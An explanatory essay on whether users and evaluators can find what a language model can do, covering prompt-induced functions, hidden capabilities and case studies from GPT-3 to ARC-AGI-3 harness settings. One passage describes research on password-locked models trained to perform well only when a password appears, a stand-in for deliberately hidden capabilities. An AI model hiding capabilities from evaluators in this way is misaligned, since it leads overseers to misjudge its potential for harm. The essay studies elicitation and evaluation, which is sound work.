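# Finding the prompt: whether users and evaluators can discover what a language model can do

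## What does it mean to find a function in a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and produces more text to follow it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to translate letters, summarise reports, write code and answer questions on almost any subject. A person gets the model to perform a task by writing a suitable input, called a prompt. The same model can perform a different task when given a different prompt, even though nobody programmed each task separately.

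Ordinary software lists its functions in menus and a manual, but a language model comes with only an empty text box. Its developers have no complete list of the tasks it performs well or the prompts that elicit them, so they learn about both largely by trying, as users do. A poor answer therefore has at least two possible explanations: the model cannot do the task, or the person has not found a prompt that gets the model to do it. The difference matters to a user deciding whether to give up on a tool, and it matters much more to a company deciding whether to declare a model too weak to be dangerous.

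### How a text predictor comes to perform tasks

Developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting how books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. The result is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses an example to explain why this training produces more than fluent prose. If a document contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, the model has to multiply the numbers to continue it correctly. Training on prediction therefore favours weights that let the model do arithmetic.

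A base model performs a task when doing so is the most likely continuation of the text. If a transcript shows an assistant answering a user's requests helpfully and ends with a new request, the probable continuation is a helpful answer. Marks and colleagues mention an early prompt of this kind with fourteen sample conversations. In post-training, developers train the model further on such dialogues so that accurate and helpful replies become probable without the samples. Fine-tuning is further training of the weights on examples of one task.

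A model's weights stay frozen while it generates text, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) emphasises, so a prompt steers the model only while it is part of the input. A user can also prompt the model to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. The model can use these written steps to reach its answer because each new word depends on all the text before it. Developers now train many models to produce such reasoning even when the prompt doesn't request it.

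Failures in selecting a task are easiest to see in an older model. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the instruction "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. When the model failed, it most often wrote another French sentence. The prompt allowed this, since a French passage can run to several sentences. Adding a line break after the sentence or quotation marks around it made a translation more likely. The most dependable layout put the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it, so that hardly anything except a translation could plausibly come next. On the larger of two GPT-3 versions, this layout scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, against 18.7 for their rerun of OpenAI's own prompt without examples. This result covers only one task and one old family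 of models, but the weights were the same in both runs, and the better prompt did not teach the model any French. Reynolds and McDonell called what the prompt did "task location".

### Schlangen's definitions

Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, gives this picture an exact vocabulary. A function, in the mathematical sense, is a rule that assigns an output to each input, and Schlangen's proposal is to see a language model as something that approximates many such rules, each on the strength of a description. A prompt has this form:

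[itd, {((x₁, y₁), e₁), …, ((xₖ, yₖ), eₖ)}, xₜ]

Suppose a school secretary turns teachers' notes into text messages for parents. The *intensional task description*, itd, is the instruction in words: "Rewrite this note as a message to parents, in plain language, two sentences at most." The pairs (x, y) are examples, such as last week's note about swimming lessons and the message sent to parents. Schlangen calls these pairs the *extensional* task description. Each pair can have a comment e, such as "good, but a little stiff". The target xₜ is the item to work on now, such as today's note about a museum trip. A task description must include the instruction, the examples, or both.

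Tomorrow there will be another note. The secretary keeps everything else and replaces xₜ, which is exactly the step that turns a prompt into a function:

f̂ = λx. sample(M, [itd, {(x₁, y₁, e₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ, eₖ)}, x])

Here M is the model, "sample" is the procedure that draws a response from it, and λx means "for any input x, return the following". Schlangen calls f̂ the *prompt-induced function*. It maps every note to the message the model returns when given this description and the note. The *intended function*, f*, is the mapping the secretary had in mind.

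The functions f̂ and f* can easily differ. The secretary wants every date and sum of money to survive the rewriting, but never wrote that down because it seemed obvious. Suppose the message about the museum includes the date, but the message made from a long note about vaccination forms leaves out the deadline. Then f̂ and f* agree on one input and differ on another, so the good message about the museum didn't prove that the secretary had found the right function. The bad message doesn't show what went wrong, either. The description may have been too thin, or the model may lose dates from long notes however clearly someone asks for them. To find out, the secretary can add "keep all dates and amounts", which gives a new task description and hence a new function, and run that function on the same notes.

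The formula slightly simplifies real use. Sampling usually involves chance, so the same note can produce different messages on different runs. For tasks like summarising, Schlangen grants that a set of acceptable outputs is a better model than a single correct output. A program may also remove the chain of thought before it reads the answer, but this only applies another function to the output of f̂.

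Schlangen deliberately leaves open whether the model retrieves a stored function or puts together a new one from the description. *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (Chollet, 2023) takes the first view and describes a prompt as a query to a vast database of programs. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" are the key to a program, while "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. A slightly different wording retrieves a neighbouring program that behaves slightly differently, so there is no reason to expect the first wording to be the best one. Chollet offered this only as a mental model. The mathematical treatment in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) does not assume a database and treats an instruction placed before the data as a function applied at run time. The choice between these views changes little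 for someone searching for a function, who in either case can only try a task description and look at the f̂ that results.

### Discoverability and stability

With these terms Schlangen describes an ideal, the *universal function approximator*. It would have to meet five conditions:

1. People can find any desirable function through a *natural* task description, one that an informed layperson could come up with and that needs no tuning to the quirks of a particular model.
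2. The function behaves well even on extreme inputs, whatever the training data contained.
3. Inputs from outside its intended domain cannot derail it, including hostile ones that contain a task description of their own.
4. It produces no undesirable output, even output of the right general type.
5. Changes of wording that leave the meaning alone make no difference to which function the description brings out.

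Schlangen concluded in 2024 that no such system existed. The conditions on extreme inputs, hostile inputs and undesirable output concern a function that somebody has already found. For example, if a teacher's note ends with "now translate this into Polish", the secretary's function should turn that sentence into part of the message, not obey it.

The other two conditions concern the search itself. One requires *discoverability*, meaning that a natural description should be enough to find any desirable function, and the other requires *stability*, meaning that rewording the description should not matter. Schlangen names both properties in the paper's abstract without assigning them to particular conditions, but this reading fits.

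Discoverability and stability are different properties, and a model can have either without the other. If one in five natural wordings of a request brings out the intended function, a layperson can find it, so it is discoverable to some extent, but stability is poor. A person who tries a single wording succeeds 20 per cent of the time. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, though the real figure is probably lower because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. A model could also be perfectly stable but useless for the task, if every natural wording led to the same wrong function.

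### Exhibited, possessed, hidden

So far the question has been which function a given description brings out, but people who ask what a model "can do" mean something broader. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give a short account of this broader meaning in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They call it informal because they knew of no rigorous one.

A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task, so a single answer, good or bad, doesn't settle the matter. Later work has tried to make this definition more precise. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar test items, because a single failure may come from an unlucky sample, an ambiguous question or a program that misread the answer.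 *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the model's probability of solving a given problem under a limited computing budget. The problem counts as reliably solvable above a threshold δ and as out of reach below a tiny bound ε. Between the two, the model succeeds occasionally, and a correct answer may be a lucky guess. Where to put δ depends on the use. One success in fifty attempts may be enough for a mathematician who can check proofs by machine, but not for the school secretary.

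A model *possesses* a capability if it exhibits the capability under some "reasonable" prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues call a prompt reasonable if it does not itself effectively provide the capability. For translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the model would then be showing that it can look words up. These two cases are clear enough, but people disagree about prompts that fall between them.

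A capability is *hidden* from someone if the model has it but that person does not know a prompt that elicits it. The same capability can therefore be hidden from some people and not others. If the instruction "keep all dates and amounts" fixes the secretary's messages, the model already had the capability, and it was hidden from the secretary but perhaps not from a colleague. A capability can also be hidden on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password.

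The paper states that this definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, since a prompt that nobody has tried might bring it out. It also states that the definition covers only prompts, so it leaves out whatever a little fine-tuning would add, which someone with access to the weights could exploit.

### Who is searching, among which prompts, for how long?

A model possesses a function if a suitable prompt exists, and that condition is easy to meet in theory. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that can compute every computable function if it receives the right prompt. The theorem is about a network constructed for the proof, so it does not establish which functions a commercial model will compute or how to find the prompt. In a related result, Petrov and colleagues showed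 that a relatively small model can approximate any continuous function through prompting alone, but *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the prompts in their construction are unrealistically long.

Experiments on trained models raise a different difficulty, which is that a short string can often force a model to produce a token (a word or piece of a word) chosen in advance. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with an input signal. For passages from Wikipedia, a program searched for a short string that would make the model produce a chosen token next. With strings of at most ten tokens, the true next token was reachable at least 97 per cent of the time, and the 75 tokens that the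 model rated likeliest were reachable at least 85 per cent of the time. Some of the least likely tokens became the likeliest after the program added four tokens or fewer. The models were small ones from 2023, the largest with 40 billion weights.

This does not mean that those models had nearly every capability. The program knew the desired token beforehand and could use a new string, even gibberish, for each passage, whereas a task description has to work for all inputs, including those whose answers the writer doesn't know. The experiment does show that the claim "some prompt produces this output" is almost empty unless we specify which prompts count. Bhargava and colleagues limit prompt length in their own measure. They call a model k-ε controllable on a dataset if prompts of at most k tokens can produce all but at most a fraction ε of the desired outputs.

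Besides length, one can limit the time spent searching, as *Taming AI Bots* (2023) does. Given unlimited time, a well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence with some probability, so the question of control is trivial. If the time is limited to a prompt engineer's working day, the model can reach fewer sentences, and whether anyone can steer it to a particular meaning is no longer a trivial question.

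Discoverability therefore needs three things filled in before it has a definite value: a searcher S, a class of prompts C and a budget B. The working definition from here on is:

D(S, C, B) is the probability that S, within a budget of B, finds a task description in C under which the model exhibits the capability.

This combines Schlangen's natural descriptions, one possible choice of C, with the idea that a capability is hidden from a particular person. The budget may be a number of attempts, an amount of time or a sum of money for computing. The search also depends on S's abilities, especially the ability to recognise success. The secretary can easily see that a date is missing. But if the messages had to be in Polish and the secretary couldn't read Polish, a hundred attempts would be little better than one, because the secretary couldn't tell good wordings from bad ones.

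The same capability can therefore correctly receive both a high and a low score, depending on who is searching and how. An engineer with two hundred graded examples and a program that tries thousands of wordings (a method called prompt optimisation) may almost certainly find a capability that a person with a spare minute would almost certainly miss.

Users and evaluators fill in the definition very differently. A chatbot user usually wants one result. Schlangen works through a conversation in which a user asks how inflation, unemployment and economic output are connected, and then asks for the same again "like I'm five". In the formal terms, the first answer has become an example judged to be at the wrong level. The user will stop at the first explanation that works for them, and won't care whether the same wording would also work for a question about photosynthesis until that question comes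 up.

An evaluator, who tests models for a developer, a government or a research group, wants to know the most a model can do. Trying to bring out a model's best performance is usually called elicitation, and it can involve tools and further training as well as prompts. If the effort is too weak, the evaluator measures less than the model could do, which is called under-elicitation. An evaluator needs good answers across representative inputs, so one good answer is not enough. A run of bad answers is even less conclusive, since the prompts may be at fault. A user who misses a capability loses some convenience, but Greenblatt and colleagues warn that developers who underestimate a model's potential for harm could make catastrophic decisions about releasing it. An evaluator with two weeks and a few dozen prompts is in effect predicting what everybody else will find later, with more time and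 with prompts the evaluator never thought of.

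## Which capabilities were found late, and does it still happen?

Predictions about what other people will get out of a model have publicly failed several times. In the best-documented cases, someone published a poor result and someone else soon got a much better one from the same weights. In the earlier cases the second person changed a few lines of text, and in 2026 the change was to the software around the model.

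### GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

OpenAI gave outside testers access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, and the programmer Kevin Lacker soon quizzed it and described the results in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. The model did well on simple facts, such as who was president of the United States in 1955, but it answered meaningless questions just as smoothly. According to its answers, a blade of grass has one eye, a quoit contains three bonks, and it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. From these answers, GPT-3 seemed unable to tell a real question from gibberish.

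Nick Cammarata of OpenAI blamed the prompt. GPT-3 continues a conversation the way the AI character in it would, and nothing in Lacker's text suggested a character who objects to nonsense questions. GPT-3 began to object after Cammarata added two examples of such questions and an opening that described a brilliant AI who answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense.

Cammarata had tried only a few prompts and thought the result might have been luck, so a blog post, *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, tested a longer version of the prompt on new questions. GPT-3 objected to 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The writer Gwern Branwen concluded from episodes like this one that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." For Branwen, one failed prompt is weak evidence that a model can't do something, because another prompt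 might work.

The maxim is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves open which knowledge the successful prompt has proved. A prompt can make a model readier to say "nonsense" without making it any better at telling nonsense from sense. As a rough model, write the odds of an objection to question q under prompt p as

log [P(objection) / P(answer)] = a(q) + b(p)

where a(q) is the part that depends on the question and b(p) is the part that the prompt adds to every question alike. With randomness switched off, GPT-3 prints whichever continuation is likelier. For the question about bonks in a quoit, the first word of "yo be real" had a probability of 36 per cent and the first word of an ordinary answer had 17.5 per cent. A prompt with a slightly lower b would have tipped the same question back to "A quoit has two bonks."

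Raising b, the model's readiness to object, makes it object more often to every kind of question. If a(q) were identical for every question, GPT-3 would reject sensible questions as often as nonsense, but raising b would still make it look better on a test made up only of nonsense. A fair test therefore has to compare the rejection rates for the two kinds of question. In the blog post, GPT-3 rejected 93 per cent of the nonsense questions and 19 per cent of the sensible ones, a gap that readiness alone can't explain. Lacker's prompt had kept b so low that the model objected to none of the nonsense questions, so his quiz could not show whether a(q) differed between the two kinds.

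It is less clear what a(q) measured. GPT-3 rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both examples in the prompt that began with "How" were nonsense. Two sensible "How" examples fixed this, and the tally of 29 counts the corrected answer as a success. GPT-3 also rejected five of ten sensible questions that nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra ate on the day she met Caesar. The post also rewrote the prompt's nonsense examples as eight sensible questions, which it left out of the tally. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?"

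Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He gave it a similar prompt with a third option, "I don't know", for questions that make sense but exceed the model's knowledge. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to two odd but meaningful questions: whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet.

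Davis also reran some of the questions with an earlier prompt that lacked the third option. GPT-3 still rejected the questions it had rejected before, but it gave wrong answers where it had previously said "I don't know". Its knowledge was the same in both runs and only the permitted replies differed, so the prompt had changed its readiness to say it didn't know. From a very small sample, Davis judged GPT-3 better than chance at sorting the three kinds of question but "certainly not reliable". Lacker's quiz made the model look incapable of something it could partly do, and the "yo be real" prompt made it seem to understand nonsense when it was only detecting strangeness, rather crudely.

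### Five words and a jump in arithmetic

By early 2022, language models were widely known to be bad at word problems that take several steps. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) tested a version of GPT-3 from that year by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question and letting the model write. Kojima and colleagues then appended a second request for the final answer alone, so that a program could grade it.

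On MultiArith, a collection of school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. On GSM8K, a harder collection, it rose from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent. The added sentence contains no arithmetic and no hint about any particular problem, so this is about as clean a case of a hidden capability as one could ask for. (Why written reasoning helps a model is a separate matter.)

Kojima and colleagues also tried other sentences on MultiArith, and these scores say more about the search than the headline result does:

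| Sentence added after the question | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

Nearly any sentence that encouraged reasoning worked, and irrelevant ones did nothing. Good prompts were therefore natural and fairly common, and a layperson who thought of asking the model to show its reasoning would probably have found one on the first or second try. Most people hadn't thought of asking, although Reynolds and McDonell had suggested the third sentence in the table in 2021. Evidently, most people can miss a capability even when a good prompt for it has been published, if nobody has measured how much the prompt helps.

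### Flat curves that turned steep

Low scores across a series of models can mislead researchers about future models as well as the ones tested. Researchers forecast by plotting accuracy against model size, and if this *scaling curve* is flat, they tend to infer that larger models of the same kind won't do better.

BIG-Bench, a collection of more than two hundred tasks, produced several flat curves. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) picked out 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater, and called them BIG-Bench Hard. Earlier evaluations had shown the models a few example questions with their answers. Suzgun and colleagues also wrote out the reasoning in each example, without further training the models. With these prompts, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and OpenAI's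 Codex on 17.

In a task called Web of Lies, the model reads a chain of statements about who lies and who tells the truth, and decides whether the last person is truthful. With the standard prompt, PaLM scored about 50 per cent at every size, which is chance. When the examples in the prompt included written reasoning, the smallest version scored about 45 per cent and the largest nearly 100, so the lack of improvement with size under the standard prompt was due at least as much to the prompt as to the models.

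These prompts arguably did more than ask. A worked example for Web of Lies demonstrates the procedure (take the people one at a time and note whether each is truthful), so it comes closer to supplying the capability than Kojima's sentence does. "The same model with a better prompt" can therefore mean a model that was given an instruction or one that was shown how to do the task. The demonstrations were not enough by themselves, though, since the small models received the same ones and still guessed.

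Whether a prompt helps can also depend on the model's size. Someone who tried written reasoning on the smallest PaLM would have seen no benefit, and might reasonably have dropped the idea before testing it on the largest.

### Did prompting find most of what models can do?

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) generalise from such cases, arguing that nearly every major capability attributed to language models was first discovered by trying a prompt. Their examples include learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, chain of thought, and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and then trains on the revisions. They distinguish *prompt engineering*, the search for the wording that scores best, from *prompt science*, which varies inputs to test a falsifiable claim, such as the claim that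 "let's think step by step" raises scores on mathematics tests.

The historical claim that new capabilities were discovered through prompting is largely right about 2020 to 2022. It is somewhat easier to satisfy than it sounds, because Holtzman and Tan define prompting as giving a model language and observing what comes out, and it is hard to see how anyone could first notice a new behaviour in any other way. Even when prompting reveals a capability, training produced it, and in Constitutional AI further training is half of the method.

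Their own examples also include abilities that proved more limited on closer testing. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) reported many new abilities in an early GPT-4 after exploratory prompting. McCoy and colleagues later found that some of them held only in part. GPT-4 could decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, but had trouble encoding the same cipher. It also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with other shifts. As with "yo be real", though in a stronger model, the first good results were real but the function behind them was narrower than it looked.

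Holtzman and Tan describe a pattern in which developers build a prompting trick into training once it proves useful, and people then stop calling it prompting. Chain of thought began as worked examples, was shortened to the phrase "Let's think step by step", and then became part of how developers train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. If that account is correct, the phrase should by now have lost most of its effect.

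### What the old phrases are still worth

A group at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania repeatedly tested popular prompting advice on models in its *Prompting Science Reports* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, from 2025). The tests mostly used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For the first report, the researchers asked each question a hundred times under each condition so that they would not mistake a lucky answer for an effect of the prompt.

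The second report covers step-by-step requests. Models without built-in reasoning still gained, by at most about 13 percentage points, although the request sometimes made them miss questions they otherwise answered correctly. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 3. The request also made the reasoning models take 20 to 80 per cent longer. Three years earlier, the gain on MultiArith was 61 points. The tests differ in difficulty and format, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is in the direction that Holtzman and Tan's account predicts.

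Other prompting techniques did worse. In the first report, "please" and "I order you" made no consistent difference to the average score, though either could change the result on a single question by tens of points. Users can't exploit those effects because nobody knows in advance which questions will benefit from which tone. The third report found no general benefit from offering the model a tip or threatening it. According to the fourth, telling a model that it is an expert in the subject generally doesn't make its factual answers more accurate.

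These reports are good evidence against a particular kind of folklore. They are weaker evidence that wording no longer matters, because a multiple-choice question specifies the task almost completely. It states what to decide and lists the permitted answers, so a model is very unlikely to perform the wrong task. GPQA questions therefore can't reproduce the problem of the school secretary who forgets to ask for dates and amounts. The reports also concern models from 2024 and 2025. The clearest evidence about 2026 models comes from a test in which the wording hardly changed.

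### ARC-AGI-3: the same model with and without its memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, launched in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. The first scores were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

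In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found this puzzling because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff examined the attempts and found that ARC Prize's test setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part.

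OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and replaced the deletion of old material with *compaction*, which summarises the model's earlier history when it grows too long. With these changes and the same task wording, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize largely accepted the company's explanation for its low score, despite the company's interest in making it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out setups that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer of the developer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost.

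For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize ran both versions itself. Its *standard* setup now lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The *provider adapter* uses the developer's own machinery to preserve the hidden reasoning and compact long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons:

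| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score depends heavily on reasoning effort in the standard setup but hardly at all with the adapter. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra in the standard setup at maximum effort by 34 points. ("Harness" is the engineers' word for the software part of a test setup.) Much of the reasoning in the standard runs plausibly went into reconstructing what the model had already worked out. The costs fit this reading, since the best adapter run cost about $19,000 and the best standard run about $26,000.

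Constantin's headline goes too far, however. The press compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, and as Constantin explains, Astra's score comes from the adapter and Sol's from the standard setup. But with the standard setup for both, Astra still scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8. With settings much like the adapter's, Sol had managed only 38.3 per cent, on the public games. Most of the rise between July and September came from a better model, and the choice of setup then determined whether that model scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent.

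The gap was still there in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 per cent in the standard setup, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 per cent.

The provider adapter seems to reveal a capability more than supply one. It contains nothing about any game and works across all of them, so it seems closer to letting a person keep their notebook than to handing them the answers. In an earlier experiment with Duke University, the setup did supply the capability, because the people who built it had put their own understanding of a particular game into it. With that setup, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third setup where it could write and run its own programs, and it built maze solvers and models of moving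 guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is reasonable, since its human testers had no such help.

There is still a case for the standard setup. ARC Prize wants the same interface for every developer, and holds that a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. On that view, 70.3 per cent is a valid measure of how well the model manages with visible notes alone. But anyone who took it as the most GPT-6.2 Astra can do would have underestimated the model by thirty points.

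### Easier, or moved elsewhere?

For short, well-specified questions, finding a prompt that works has become easier. In 2022, a user needed to know a trick to get decent arithmetic out of GPT-3. Today's reasoning models work through the steps without being asked, and the Wharton results suggest that most of the remaining tricks are not worth learning. For these questions, D(S, C, B), the chance that a given searcher succeeds within a given budget, is now fairly high even for someone who describes the task in ordinary words and tries once.

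On long tasks, the 2026 gains came from changing what remained in the model's context after its hundredth action. Rewording the prompt could not have restored reasoning that the software had deleted. The class C that a searcher has to explore now includes memory and tools as well as text. Evaluators still change the wording too. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize rewrote its standard instructions when it tested Opus 4.8, so that they explicitly invited the model to carry notes forward. ARC Prize published no comparison of the old and new wording, so the effect of the change is unknown.

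Corrections may also be arriving faster. Suzgun's paper came about four months after the BIG-Bench paper, whereas OpenAI published its explanation less than three weeks after the date ARC Prize's *Results* gives for GPT-5.6. But a list of late discoveries can only include capabilities that somebody discovered. OpenAI looked because the score clashed with what its staff already knew about the model, and because a low score was embarrassing. A low score on an obscure task, or one that everybody expected, gives nobody a reason to look. Even known problems don't always lead to a second test. ARC Prize did not rerun the six models it had tested with the old instructions, because doing so would have cost an estimated $40,000.

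The ARC-AGI-3 case is also unusual because the evaluators missed a capability that ordinary customers were already using. The two settings that tripled Sol's score were switched on in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so customers had been using the model with its memory intact without knowing the settings existed.

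## Why can a model hold a capability that an ordinary request does not bring out?

The first low scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from test software that deleted the model's reasoning, but the GPT-3 surprises of 2020 had no such outside cause. Lacker and Cammarata used the same model and only their prompts differed, so the explanation must lie in how a model responds to text. Researchers have at least five explanations, which fit different cases and sometimes overlap. They suggest different remedies to someone searching for a prompt. A model that performs the wrong task may need an example, while one that performs the right task badly may need room to write out its working.

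### The prompt as evidence about the task

A model predicts text better if it can infer from the opening what kind of document it is continuing. A short biography, for instance, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that prompts with examples work because of the same inference. They call the hidden property that shapes a document its *concept*. When a prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The list doesn't look like a biography, but its examples still point to the link between names and nationalities that biographies contain.

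In the formula that Xie and colleagues use, the model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it has learned:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor is what the model would write if it were certain of the concept. The second is the concept's weight given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the concept's prior probability (roughly how common it was in training) times the probability of the prompt under that concept.

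Suppose that the school secretary's request fits just two functions, one that keeps every date in a note and one that drops small details. The second is nine times as probable at the outset. The secretary then adds examples, each of which is four times as probable under the function that keeps the dates, so each one multiplies the odds by four:

| Examples in the prompt | Odds of the wanted task | Probability |
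|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% |

Without examples, only about one message in ten would come from the wanted function, although the model can carry it out. Examples help only if they distinguish the two functions. If their notes contain no dates, both functions produce the same messages, the ratio is 1 instead of 4, and a hundred examples leave the probability at 10 per cent. A rare task is less of an obstacle than an ambiguous prompt, since seven good examples would raise the probability to 62 per cent even at prior odds of 1 to 9,999.

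Xie and colleagues prove that the model settles on the right concept as the number of examples grows without limit. Their main condition, *distinguishability*, requires each example to provide more evidence for the wanted concept than the prompt's unnatural format can cancel. They also assume that the wanted concept is one of those behind the training data, so in their theory examples select an existing task rather than teach a new one. The proof covers artificial text from hidden Markov models, simple random processes in which each word depends on an unseen state. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

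Some researchers doubt that language models do Bayesian inference. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that Falck and colleagues found that language models violate the martingale property. This property means roughly that a Bayesian learner's forecasts should not drift, on average, when it learns from data drawn from those same forecasts. Falck and colleagues argue that a system without this property isn't doing Bayesian inference, even if its answers improve with examples.

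The formula can still be a good approximation. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and two other assistants of similar size. Their prompts contained up to 128 sample exchanges in which an assistant answered yes or no as a certain personality would, such as a narcissist. They also used *activation steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the numbers that a model computes internally. They described the effect of both as

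log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

where examples change the last term and steering changes the prior. On data left out of the fitting, predictions from this equation correlated with the models' actual probabilities at r = 0.98. That is a very close fit, but Bigelow and colleagues estimated the prior and the strength of the evidence from the models' behaviour, so nobody could have calculated the answers beforehand from the training data.

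They also found that each additional example added less evidence, with the total growing with N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α is a fitted constant. If α were 0.5, the secretary's three examples would count as only 1.7, and the probability would be 55 per cent instead of 88. The small transformers in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) had almost no uncertainty left about the type of task after three or four examples, about as many as the secretary needs. According to *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), however, Bayesian retrieval is only one of two ways in which transformers infer a task, and it applies to tasks that a model memorised in training.

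### Answers that need written steps

A model can identify the task correctly and still fail because it has to answer before it has done enough steps of computation. To produce each token, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. It can work on all the words in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes this combination as vast parallel and limited serial computation.

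Following a ball under five cups through a long list of swaps is hard for a transformer with a fixed number of layers, because the effect of each swap depends on where the ball is. If the model writes down the position after every swap, each new token starts another pass through the layers, which can use the position already written. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with T written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. Without those steps, it can solve only a much smaller class of problems, however long its input.

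*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports an experiment on word problems of finite groups, which are mathematically related to the cup game. Small transformers with a chain of thought reached perfect accuracy at every input length, but accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain of thought.

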